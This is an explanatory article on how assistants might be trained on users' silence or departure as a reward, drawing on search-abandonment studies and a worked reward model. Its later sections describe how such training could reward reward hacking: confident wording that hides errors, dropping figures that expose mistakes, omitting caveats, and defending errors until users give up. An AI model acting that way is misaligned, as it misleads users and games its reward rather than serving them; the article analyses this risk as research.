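# What conversation-ending and no-follow-up signals reward when used to train assistants

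## What are conversation-ending and no-follow-up signals, and how do they become a reward?

Conversation-ending and no-follow-up signals are records of how people behave after an AI assistant answers them. A conversation-ending signal records that the user left the chat after an answer, whatever the reason. A no-follow-up signal records that the user sent nothing further about an answer, and developers count that silence as a sign of success. Developers of chatbots, voice assistants and customer-service agents collect these records to evaluate their products. Some also turn them into a reward, the score that an assistant's training is meant to raise.

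Suppose a user asks an assistant when the Suez Canal opened. The assistant replies "1869" and the user closes the app, most likely because that was all they wanted. If the assistant had replied "1859", the year digging began, the user might well have closed the app too, believing the wrong date. Other users would close it because they doubted the answer and went to check an encyclopedia, because they had already asked twice and gave up, or because the phone rang. The log would record the same thing in every case, an answer with no follow-up message.

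Researchers call such entries implicit feedback, meaning evidence of what a user thought of an answer, based on what the user did. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Besides going silent after an answer, a user may rephrase the request, correct the assistant, ask a further question that builds on the answer, or turn to a new topic. A user who leaves may also come back another day, which companies track as a return rate, the share of users who come back within a set period.

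The two signals in the title overlap but are not the same. A user who moves from the canal to a pasta recipe has sent no follow-up about the canal, though the conversation continues. If a user types "that's wrong" and quits after the assistant apologizes, the conversation has ended, but the transcript contains a follow-up complaint.

Developers want behavioural data because ratings are scarce. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, but only about 0.1% of replies get one, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Written praise is also rare. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from a public collection of chats. It classed 1% as positive about the previous answer, 17% as negative and 82% as expressing no opinion of it. The established alternative, paying annotators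 to compare answers, is expensive, and Han and colleagues object that annotators working from written guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, favour behavioural data mainly because it accumulates in the logs without anyone having to rate anything.

### From a log to a reward

A developer first decides what counts as the next event and how long to wait for it. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019), a paper on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, treated requests as one session if no more than 45 seconds separated each from the next. Customer-service companies wait longer. Older rules from Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, gave the customer 24 hours to ask for more help before the conversation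 counted as a "soft resolution". Under the rules in Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the wait is 72 hours, and a second AI system must also confirm that the answer was relevant, though a relevant answer can still be wrong. With any time limit, a mistake that the user discovers after it has passed doesn't appear in the record.

Next the developer turns the event into a label. The Alexa work is an unusually plain example, because Ponnusamy and colleagues defined success as the absence of failure. They took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and added an ending to every session. The ending was "failure" if the user cut Alexa off with a command such as "stop", or left after Alexa had reported that it could not carry out the request. Apart from some edge cases, every other session got "success". They then estimated each request's chance of success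 by counting:

chance of success = times a "success" ending came directly after the request ÷ times the request occurred

A request scored 0.6 if it appeared 100 times in the logs and the user stopped talking without complaining after 60 of them. The system used these scores to rewrite requests that tended to fail. When Alexa heard "play maj and dragons", it could substitute "play imagine dragons", because other customers had rephrased the request that way and then stopped asking.

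This rule is reasonable for songs, since anyone can hear that the wrong one is playing. It is much less safe for facts, because it counts an exchange as a failure if the user leaves after "Sorry, I can't find that" but as a success if the user leaves after a fluent wrong date. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) describes a later Amazon system that supplemented the rule with a separate quality model, which added its predictions of defects to the logs before training.

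Written chats give developers more information than voice commands, and developers now commonly have a language model classify each user message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used one positive category, praise, and four negative ones: rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for information that the answer should have contained. They also labelled 109 full conversations by hand and had the small model GPT-4o-mini sort the same messages into positive, negative and no feedback. The model matched their hand labels 55% of the time. Peng and colleagues used a larger model, checked 200 of its labels, and found the positive and negative ones mostly accurate. A better labeller evidently helps, but only when the user has written a message for it to classify.

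Developers can then use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts the score a reply would receive. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million chatbot replies, labeling each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. The model estimates the probability of a heart for any reply, including replies no user has seen, so it can be used for reinforcement learning. The assistant produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of replies more likely. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its original version. To reward the absence of a follow-up instead of a heart, a developer would change only the label, giving 1 to each reply that drew no follow-up. The reward model would then learn to predict which replies draw no follow-up, and the procedure would not check whether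 those replies were true.

Some developers leave out the reward model and train on the user's reaction itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training the Qwen coding models, makes the case for this: users' intentions are too varied for a reward model to capture, and an assistant that grows more capable will exploit whatever the reward model has missed. Its authors labelled conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant, then trained on the labelled passages directly. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does not even need a label. It computes how probable each word of an answer would have been if the model had already seen the user's next message, and compares that with the word's original probability:

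signal for a word = log P(word | request, next message, earlier words) − log P(word | request, earlier words)

In the paper's example, a user asks for YES or NO only, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Words that look less likely given the complaint get a negative signal, and training makes them rarer. The calculation needs a next message, so a user who leaves silently contributes nothing to it. For the many requests that never get a next message, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses a reward model to score several candidate answers against a profile of what the user has tended to like, rather than treating silence as approval.

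Every reward described so far is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whether the answer served the user, which nobody can measure directly. Training reinforces whatever raises the proxy, and when that does nothing for the purpose behind the proxy, researchers call it reward hacking. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an account of training at the coding company Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to score well on a measure of complexity. If the reward is for users not replying, the equivalent would be any habit that stops people from asking follow-up questions without improving the answers.

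The last step is a live A/B test, in which the developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares what the two groups do. Ponnusamy and colleagues reported that their rewrites cut Alexa's defect rate by more than 30% in such tests. At Cursor, the cycle from collecting reactions to releasing an updated model takes about five hours. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the new version changed their behaviour, but it doesn't show what that behaviour means. If the test counts silent exits as successes, a version that misleads more people without their noticing can win.

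### The same event with opposite signs

Sources disagree on whether a follow-up question is a good or bad sign. Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, treat a follow-up as a sign that the user's goal was met and propose using it as a positive signal in reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues also count a relevant further question as positive engagement. By contrast, Sher writes in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the help page that sets out what Intercom charges for, that a follow-up question indicates that the customer's issue is unresolved. Liu and colleagues count a further question as negative if it asks for something the answer lacked, and otherwise leave it out.

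Silence is also ambiguous, and systems score it differently. Alexa's system recorded it as success. Under the rules that Sher describes, a customer who leaves after an answer without asking for more help counts as an "assumed resolution", even if they left frustrated. Han and colleagues' reward model in effect does the opposite, since a user who reads a good answer and leaves without tapping the heart produces a 0. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes an experiment in which small models learned each night from simulated users' reactions to the day's work. The component that interprets those reactions marks silence as unclear, so the model learns nothing from it.

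A change of subject is just as ambiguous. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as implicit approval when an engineer accepts a result and immediately adds a new requirement. But Microsoft researchers studying Copilot chats found that people often switch topics when they run into mistakes.

| What the user does next | Counted as success | Counted as failure | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a further question | Chugh and colleagues; Peng and colleagues, if relevant | Sher; Liu and colleagues, if the answer lacked something | Liu and colleagues, otherwise |
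| Says nothing more | Ponnusamy and colleagues; Sher | Han and colleagues, if there is no heart | Kongsilp |
| Moves to a new topic or task | *The Verification Horizon* | Microsoft, after a mistake | Peng and colleagues, if unrelated |
| Rephrases the request | none | Liu and colleagues; Chugh and colleagues; *The Verification Horizon* | none |

Rephrasing is the only one of these signals with general agreement on whether it counts as positive or negative. The disagreement over the others comes partly from differences in setting. Programming involves a series of tasks, so a new requirement suggests that the previous task is done, whereas someone who contacts a help desk has one problem and wants it solved. Even within one setting, the labels are often uncertain. The labelling model in *The Verification Horizon* was instructed to choose "neutral" when the label was uncertain, and it labelled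 76.6% of the engineers' replies neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

Wang and colleagues give a compact account of why a missing reaction tells so little. Take copying an answer as the behaviour of interest. In their model,

Y = Y* × T

where Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied with it, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that opinion at all. A copy requires both, so the lack of one does not prove dissatisfaction: plenty of people read a useful answer and never copy it. Complaints work the same way in reverse. A user complains only if dissatisfied and also willing to say so, and the lack of a complaint therefore does not prove satisfaction. For a factual answer there is a further condition, since a user who has not noticed an error has nothing to complain about.

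The ambiguity can even be deliberate. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant against a language model that plays the user and is instructed to send the same closing signal whether its goal has been met or it decides that the AI cannot help further. A separate judge scores the outcome, so the reward does not have to depend on the closing signal. A company that works from logs of real users leaving has no such judge unless it builds one.

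Large companies already treat a user's departure as a sign of success, at least when measuring their products. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that it also tracks whether people return. Intercom ties the measure to revenue. Sher gives the price of a resolution, confirmed or assumed, as $0.99. Intercom charges if the customer goes silent after Fin gives an answer, but not if the silence follows a clarifying question, and it cancels the charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation to ask for more help. In the feature request *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), one customer asked for a count of people who come back in a new conversation as well, arguing that leaving does not reliably show that a problem was solved.

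Intercom has also moved from measuring resolutions to training on its service data. In an earlier announcement on the Fin website, it promised custom models that would learn from "every successful resolution", but did not specify whether assumed resolutions count. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* then introduced a model trained on the company's own data and reported that one large customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. The company also reports fewer fabricated answers, so some of that rise may well be real improvement. But the rate would also rise if the new model were simply better at giving answers that sound certain and complete, so that customers see nothing left to ask. Any reward based on users' silence leaves the same doubt about whether it rises because the answers are right or because people stop asking.

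## What did search engines learn from people who leave without clicking or searching again?

Search companies had to interpret users' inaction long before anyone trained a chatbot on it. A search engine returns a page of links, each with a short extract, or snippet, under it. A click on a link suggests that it looked useful. When a user leaves the page without clicking anything, researchers call it abandonment, and for years they generally counted it as failure. They trained ranking systems on clicks, used clicks to compare rival algorithms, and looked for ways to reduce abandonment.

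This made sense while the results page only led to other pages. But by the late 2000s search engines were showing weather forecasts, share prices and local phone numbers on the page itself, and snippets had become good enough to answer some questions. Someone who searched for the weather in New York and saw the forecast had no reason to click.

### Good abandonment

Google researchers Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) named this case in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. An abandonment is good if the results page met the user's need without a click or a refined query. To find candidates, they looked in Google's logs for queries after which the user neither clicked nor searched for anything else within 24 hours. This is stricter than the usual meaning of abandonment, and it is the closest counterpart in search to a conversation that ends with an assistant's answer.

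They sampled 3,600 such queries from one week in autumn 2008, from phones and computers in the United States, China and Japan. The logs could not tell them what any user had wanted, so they judged it themselves in two rounds. In the first they looked only at the query and considered whether an ideal results page could answer it. "1 USD in GBP" passed. "Free ringtones" failed, because someone who wants a ringtone has to go somewhere to download it. Doubtful cases such as "baby come back", which may be a search for song lyrics, got a "maybe". Counting every "yes" and "maybe" gives an upper bound on the share of abandonments that could have been good:

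| Country | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

In the second round, the researchers checked the queries that had passed the first round against the pages Google returned. A search for the taxi fare from La Guardia airport failed this check because the fare was not on the page. On average, the page clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the queries checked on phones and 56% on computers. According to Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, queries whose need was clearly or possibly met made up 36% of all abandoned phone queries in the United States and 14.3% of those on computers.

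Li and colleagues concluded that it is a mistake to treat every abandonment as a bad sign, but their data are at least as strong evidence against treating every abandonment as a success. Even on American phones, the most favourable case, they judged that 45% of abandoned queries could not have been satisfied by any results page. On Japanese computers the figure was 81%. If those judgments were right, a system that scored every abandonment as a success would have been wrong at least that often.

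Some of those judgments were certainly wrong, as the researchers admit. One of them was watching a basketball game in which a team called IUPUI was playing, searched for the name on a phone, learned from the results page which university it was, and stopped there. Under their rules, the query would have counted as a search for a website and the abandonment as a bad one. They add that the opposite error, counting a bad abandonment as good, also happens.

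In the Chinese data, searches for local businesses made up about a quarter of the potentially good abandonments on computers but less than 3% on phones. Google's pages often handled these searches poorly, and the researchers suggest that phone users, who found typing a chore, had tried them before and given up on them. If so, the log contained no complaints or silent exits to reveal the failure, because these users had stopped making the searches.

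### Asking people why they left

The Google researchers guessed at what other people had wanted. Diriye and colleagues (2012), in *Leaving So Soon?*, asked searchers why they had abandoned searches, both in a survey about past abandonments and at the moment they abandoned a search. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction, so it would be wrong to label it either a success or a failure.

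A developer with a lot of data can tolerate some noise from interruptions. If the phone rings as often after good answers as after bad ones, the interruptions make the two harder to tell apart but don't favour either. Mistakes that users don't notice are a bigger problem for a reward, because they always raise a bad answer's score.

Other people who seem to have stopped searching have switched to another search engine, which the first company's log doesn't show. For *Why Searchers Switch*, Guo and colleagues installed software on searchers' computers that asked them why they had just switched. People may switch because they dislike the results, but also to get broader coverage, to verify what they found, or by accident.

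Researchers can also test for good abandonment without asking users. If people leave because the page has answered them, they should leave more often when the page contains a better answer. Chuklin and Serdyukov (2012), in *Good Abandonments in Factoid Queries*, tested this at the Russian search company Yandex. They took 883 queries of the form "what is X" or "X definition" and had assessors mark whether each of 8,830 snippets gave a full and readable answer, part of one, or none. They then compared these ratings with what users did in about 137,000 searches.

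Better snippets went with fewer clicks overall, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.20 depending on the scoring method. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) The correlation between snippet quality and abandonment was practically zero over the whole set, between −0.04 and +0.02. It became positive only for the 40% of queries with the best snippets, where it was +0.15 on one measure and around +0.1 or lower on the rest. The likeliest explanation is that two effects cancel out. Some people leave a poor page because they see nothing worth clicking, and others leave a good page because they have read the answer. The positive result supports the view that good abandonment exists, but a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so a page's abandonment rate is a very poor guide to its quality.

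### Rephrasing as a sign of dissatisfaction

Users who search again leave better evidence of whether they were satisfied. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2013) gives the example of someone who searched for "greenfield, mn accident", clicked a result and spent 36 seconds on it. A common rule counts users as satisfied if they click a result and read it for at least 30 seconds. But this user then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota". The page they had clicked described an accident in 2010, and they were most likely looking for one that had happened the day before.

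The researchers wanted to detect such rephrasings automatically, but counting shared words isn't enough. "Weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share four of their five words but ask for different things. So the researchers split each query into phrases, based on which words tend to occur together on the web. "New york city" then counts as one phrase, and the two queries share only half of their phrases. The researchers also counted near-synonyms and misspellings as matches, and gave the software the time between the queries and the similarity of the two lists of results. With all these features, the software recognised rephrasings with 87% accuracy. A rule that only compared words and required the second query to come within five minutes reached 77%.

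Researchers tested whether rephrasing a query predicts dissatisfaction, using about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine. At least three judges reviewed each session, inferred what the user wanted, and voted on whether the first query had satisfied the user.

| Evidence used to predict satisfaction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any click | 38.9% |
| A click and at least 30 seconds of reading | 56.1% |
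| A click and at least 50 seconds of reading | 60.6% |
| Whether the next query was a rephrasing | 79.2% |
| Rephrasing and clicks together | 84.2% |

Rephrasing was clearly a better signal than clicks, but its 79.2% agreement with the judges is an average of two very unequal results. The judges agreed 97.6% of the time when the software detected a rephrasing and inferred that the user was dissatisfied, but only 64.8% of the time when it detected none and inferred that the user was satisfied. A rephrasing is therefore strong evidence of failure, but a no-follow-up reward relies on the absence of one, which is only weak evidence of success.

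Two features of the test probably made rephrasing look like a better signal of dissatisfaction than it is. The judges could see the user's next query when they decided whether the user was satisfied, so a rephrasing may have swayed their votes. The test also covered only queries that were followed by another query, and about a third of the queries in the search engine's logs were not. That third includes queries from people who stopped searching, and, as the paper notes, some users give up without rephrasing.

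A second dataset in *Beyond Clicks* shows how common that is. It covers 7,628 search tasks by 218 people, who installed a browser plug-in and rated their own searches as they finished them. They were satisfied with 90% of the tasks that took a single query, and the share fell with every further query, down to 71% for tasks that took five. So stopping early went with satisfaction, at least when people could also click through and read. But most tasks took only one query, so even their lower failure rate produced many failures. Of the 1,025 unsatisfying tasks with up to five queries, 521 ended after the first, so a system that recorded failures only after a second query would have missed about half of them.

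A crude rule can also misclassify successful searches as failures. Someone looking up the heights of several celebrities will type "how tall is" again and again, quickly and without clicking, but may be happy with each answer.

### Telling good exits from bad ones

When it is unclear why someone left, what they did just before leaving may help explain it. Diriye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict why a user abandoned a search from cursor movements, scrolling and the rest of the session, and *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) added the user's earlier abandonments as evidence. Phones have no cursor, so Williams and colleagues used touch and reading time.

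They could not observe reading directly, so they estimated it from what was on the screen. Each time the user scrolled, the visible part of the page changed, and they divided the time spent on each view among the items in it according to their size:

reading time of an item = sum over all views of (seconds the view lasted × share of the screen the item filled)

An answer that fills half the screen for eight seconds and a quarter of it for another four is credited with 4 + 1 = 5 seconds of viewing time. The researchers also used the number, direction and speed of swipes.

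They then collected two datasets. In the first, 60 participants did five small tasks on a phone, such as converting a measurement or finding a celebrity's hair colour, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. In the second, paid judges looked at 3,895 queries from a digital assistant's logs and estimated how satisfied each user was. This was evidently difficult, since the first two judges disagreed on 27% of the queries.

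The patterns were plausible but weak, and few of the correlations for touch and reading exceeded 0.2 in either direction. People who swiped more were slightly less satisfied, and so were people who had more of the ordinary search results in view. People who spent more time reading an answer relative to the space it took up were slightly more satisfied. Total time on the page was not significantly related to satisfaction in either set.

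For comparison, Williams and colleagues tested a method they call "optimistic", which counts a query as successful if the user neither clicked nor rephrased it. This is almost exactly a no-follow-up signal. The table shows its results alongside those of their best classifier, which combined gestures with information about the query and the session.

| | Participants' own ratings | Judges' estimates |
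|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the optimistic rule | 61% | 53% |
| Share of its "successes" that were real | 45% | 49% |
| Accuracy if every abandonment counts as failure | 68% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 75% | 68% |

More than half of the queries that the optimistic rule counted as successes were failures, and the old assumption that every abandonment is a failure was right more often. However, this comparison somewhat understates how well silence indicates satisfaction. In the study with participants, the researchers labelled only the last query of a satisfying task as satisfied and every earlier one as dissatisfied. The rule produced about 170 false successes there, although only 80 tasks ended in dissatisfaction. Many of the errors must therefore have been queries that participants did follow up, in words the software failed to recognise as a rephrasing. Participants were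 satisfied with 194 of the 274 tasks, or 71%. If the logs had reliably marked the true end of each task, treating silence there as success would have been more accurate than the optimistic rule, but still wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

When the researchers added facts about the page itself, such as whether it contained a weather box, the classifier's accuracy rose to 78% on the participants' ratings and 70% on the judges' estimates. But they left these facts out of their main model because the search engine controls them. If weather boxes raise the predicted satisfaction, a system trained on the prediction may learn to put one at the top of every page. User behavior is harder for the system to manipulate, but the researchers describe the difference as one of degree. Reading time, for example, depends on the user, but a search engine or an assistant could raise it by making its answers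 larger or slower to read.

### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug showed one group of users very poor results. During the test, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of the main long-term goals of Bing's executives were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like an improvement by those measures even though it made the results worse.

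Queries rose because people who did not find what they wanted had to search again. People also clicked on advertisements more, because the advertisements looked more useful next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues expected neither gain to last, since users would eventually move to a competitor. They compare the effect to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

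To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of queries is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test the experimenter decides how many users see each version, so the number of users can't be used to tell which version is better. The other two factors multiply to give queries per user, which can rise whether the search engine gets better or worse. For example, users who visit five times a month and make two queries each time make ten in total. If results get worse and they need 2.2 queries each time, the total rises to 11, although nobody visits more often. If results get better and they visit six times with 1.8 queries each, the total rises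 to 10.8.

Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, because it assumed that satisfied people come back more often. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it tracks whether ChatGPT users return. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, because one session can contain several tasks, but they could not reliably tell where one task ended and the next began.

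The paper warns against simply trying to reduce Bing's queries per session. A fall in the number may mean that people find things faster, but it "may indicate abandonment", which here means giving up. The paper recommends minimising queries per session only if users complete their tasks, but it offers no measure of task completion to go with this advice. Without one, there is no way to check that the condition is met. Rewarding an assistant when users don't follow up has the same problem, because the reward doesn't measure whether they completed their tasks.

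### Long sessions with opposite causes

Even a long session is not necessarily a bad one. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) studied Bing sessions in which a user made at least three different queries on one subject. Some users were struggling to find a particular piece of information, like one who kept trying to find out whether last year's tax software would still work this year. Others were exploring, like one who began with career advice, went on to articles about employment and then looked up what a résumé is.

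Judges classed 40% of 3,000 such sessions as exploring, 23% as exploring with some struggle, and 36% as struggling, and could not judge the remaining 1%. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different queries and struggling sessions 4.36, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The judges considered more than three-quarters of the exploring sessions successful, but fewer than half of the struggling ones.

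Explorers and strugglers differed in how they changed their queries. Explorers replaced old terms with new ones, while strugglers stayed close to their first query. *Beyond Clicks* describes the same pattern. People who succeeded after several queries had often picked up a new term from a page they had just read, while people who failed kept rewording what they already knew. The classifier in *Struggling or Exploring?* used query changes, clicks and topics to identify the kind of session with 82% accuracy, compared with 64% for always guessing "exploring".

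Knowing the kind of session helped predict success. A standard model that used only the sequence of queries and clicks was right 70.8% of the time. Adding the classifier's guess about the kind of session raised this to 74.1%, and using the judges' label instead raised it to 76.8%. These gains are modest, and the authors caution that the judges were not the people searching, so the software may have learned what struggling looks like to an onlooker.

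Developers disagree over whether a follow-up question to an assistant is good or bad because of the same ambiguity. The wording of the messages might settle it, but the number of messages does not. A reward that counts every additional message against an answer would penalise one that made someone curious as heavily as one that left them stuck. Eventual success doesn't mean that all went well either, because struggling leaves people frustrated even if they finally reach their goal, as Odijk, White and colleagues (2015) note in *Struggling and Success in Web Search*.

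### Satisfied and wrong

Search researchers became fairly good at predicting satisfaction. Awadallah, Jones and Klinkner (2010) found in *Beyond DCG* that behaviour alone can accurately show whether users achieved their search goals. But in most of this work, success means that the user felt satisfied or that a judge thought so. To learn whether people left with the right answer, researchers need to know that answer from another source.

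In 2011, Ageev, Guo and colleagues turned search into a game, as the blog post *Related Work: Find It If You Can* (2014) describes. They gave about 200 paid players ten difficult factual questions, such as who bought Louisiana from Napoleon, and recorded both their searches and the answers they submitted. They classed players with at least eight correct answers as strong searchers and those with fewer than five as weak.

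Both groups tended to start with a good query, but weak searchers had more trouble recognising a good result or finding the answer in it. On hard topics, recognising a correct result was difficult in general. The players were working for a dollar and a possible bonus, so they may have behaved differently from people with questions of their own. Still, two people can type the same query and see the same page but only one of them may find the right answer, and a log does not record that difference.

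In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search*, White (2013) studied yes-or-no health questions for which physicians had supplied consensus answers. He found that around half of the answers searchers settled on were incorrect, which is about the error rate of random guessing.

White traced part of the problem to two biases that reinforce each other. Searchers preferred positive information to negative, more than the physicians' answers justified. The search engine also strongly favoured one side, usually the positive one, whether or not it was true. Someone who hopes to read "yes" and finds a page of results saying so has little reason to keep looking. The figure comes from a single field and a search engine of more than a decade ago, so it can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong today. It does show that whether people stop searching can have almost no relation to whether they have the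 right answer, even on questions that matter to them.

Better prediction of satisfaction would not have closed this gap. If White's searchers were all content with the answers they settled on, even a perfect satisfaction classifier would have labelled every search a success, though about half of the answers were wrong. No analysis of swipes, reading times or rephrasings could have separated the right answers from the wrong ones, because neither group of searchers was aware of a problem. White could separate them only because he had the physicians' answers.

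## Does a reward for silence pay for accuracy?

Users sometimes notice an AI assistant's errors and complain, so a reward for silence should favour accurate answers at least a little. How much depends on how often users notice mistakes and speak up, and on how often they ask for more when they see nothing wrong. The small mathematical model below, developed for this reference, combines these quantities.

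### A model of the reward

Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for an answer if the user sends no follow-up and 0 points if the user sends one. Its average score depends on four quantities:

- q is accuracy, the share of answers that are right.
- d is the error detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the user notices to be wrong before leaving.
- g is the share of users who leave without saying anything, among those who notice an error.
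- f is the share of users who ask something further anyway, among those who notice no error. They may be curious, or the answer may have left something out.

Every answer then falls into one of three cases:

| Case | How often it happens | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | q | 1 − f |
| The answer is wrong and the user doesn't notice | (1 − q) × (1 − d) | 1 − f |
| The answer is wrong and the user notices | (1 − q) × d | g |

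The chance of silence is the same for a right answer and an unnoticed wrong one, because in both cases the user believes the answer. Multiplying each row across and adding the results gives

expected reward = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − d)(1 − f) + (1 − q)dg

which simplifies to

expected reward = (1 − f) − (1 − q) × d × (1 − f − g)

An assistant that never made a mistake would score 1 − f, the usual chance of silence. Mistakes lower the score only if users notice them, which happens in a share (1 − q) × d of all exchanges. A noticed mistake lowers an exchange's expected score by 1 − f − g, where g is the chance of silence after such a mistake.

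Take an assistant that is right 80% of the time. Its users notice one error in five, 30% of those who notice leave without comment, and 30% of users who notice nothing wrong ask a further question. With q = 0.8, d = 0.2 and f = g = 0.3,

expected reward = 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.684

These values are only illustrative, but they imply that 14% of wrong answers draw a complaint (0.2 × 0.7). An experiment with a working chatbot found a similar rate. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. They gave 177 learners a textbook, access to search engines and the offer of a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who met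 errors got 25 to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

### What raises the score

The table shows how the score changes when one thing about the assistant or its users changes and the rest stays the same.

| Change | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.684 |
| The assistant makes half as many errors (q = 0.9) | 0.692 |
| Users notice half as many of its errors (d = 0.1) | 0.692 |
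| More of the users who notice an error leave without comment (g = 0.5) | 0.692 |
| The assistant makes no errors at all (q = 1) | 0.700 |
| Fewer of the users who notice no error ask for more (f = 0.2) | 0.780 |

So a reward for silence does encourage accuracy. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of silence from 62% to 70%, a gain of d × (1 − f − g), or 0.08. But halving the error rate has exactly the same effect as halving the share of errors that users notice, because the formula depends only on the product of the two, and training would favour whichever was easier to achieve.

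Confident wording alone can make errors harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgment by an AI model and its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had inserted an error in most of the examples, and they varied the tone with words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". When the wording was hedged, 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system were about the same across all three tones.

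These shares appear to include people who read sound reasoning, so they don't measure detection alone. But if switching from hedged to confident wording cut detection by a fifth, as it cut the reports, d in the worked example would fall from 0.20 to 0.16. That would increase the reward as much as raising accuracy from 80% to 84%.

An assistant could also make errors harder to notice by removing the clues that reveal them. Suppose it claims that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gives Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. A careful reader can see from the figures that the claim is wrong. Correcting the claim would remove the contradiction, but so would leaving out the figures, and a reward for silence would reinforce both.

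Conversations in which users notice an error and give up also count as successes. If an assistant defends its mistakes, or apologises and repeats them, people may learn that correcting it is a waste of time. That would raise both g and the reward.

By far the largest gain in the table comes from lowering f. Cutting it by ten points adds almost ten points to the score, because f applies to every exchange except the 4% in which a user notices an error. An assistant could lower f in good ways, such as answering the obvious next question in advance, but it could also stop mentioning exceptions and alternatives, or present an uncertain answer as settled. The gain can outweigh a great deal of inaccuracy. With f = 0.2, an assistant that is wrong 40% of the time scores 0.76, while one that is never wrong but has f = 0.3 scores 0.70.

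In an A/B test, a developer would need about 53,000 conversations in each group to detect that the assistant makes half as many errors, but only about 330 to detect that f has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2. Both figures assume the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. Large companies have plenty of conversations, but a team that tries many small changes and keeps the clear winners will mostly keep changes that lower f.

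The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Because 62% of users stay silent after a wrong answer, saying "I don't know" instead increases the reward only if more than 62% stay silent after that, regardless of how satisfied users are. That seems unlikely, because a user who got no answer still has a reason to ask.

In some settings, accuracy could lower the score. Accuracy raises it only if f + g is below 1, that is, if people who notice an error are more likely to write back than people who notice none. In a hypothetical history app, half the users who notice no mistake ask for more (f = 0.5), and 60% of those who notice one leave (g = 0.6). With q = 0.8 and d = 0.2 as before, the app would score 0.504, compared with 0.500 if it never made a mistake.

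### Where the assumptions break

The formula assumes that nobody suspects a right answer. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, 15.5% of people who read sound reasoning reported an error in it. Call this false-alarm rate a, and suppose that people who wrongly suspect an error behave like those who rightly notice one. Then the gain from replacing a wrong answer with a right one is no longer d × (1 − f − g) but

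(d − a) × (1 − f − g)

Rewarding silence favors accuracy only if users doubt wrong answers more often than right ones. They may not do so on subjects where the error sounds more plausible than the truth.

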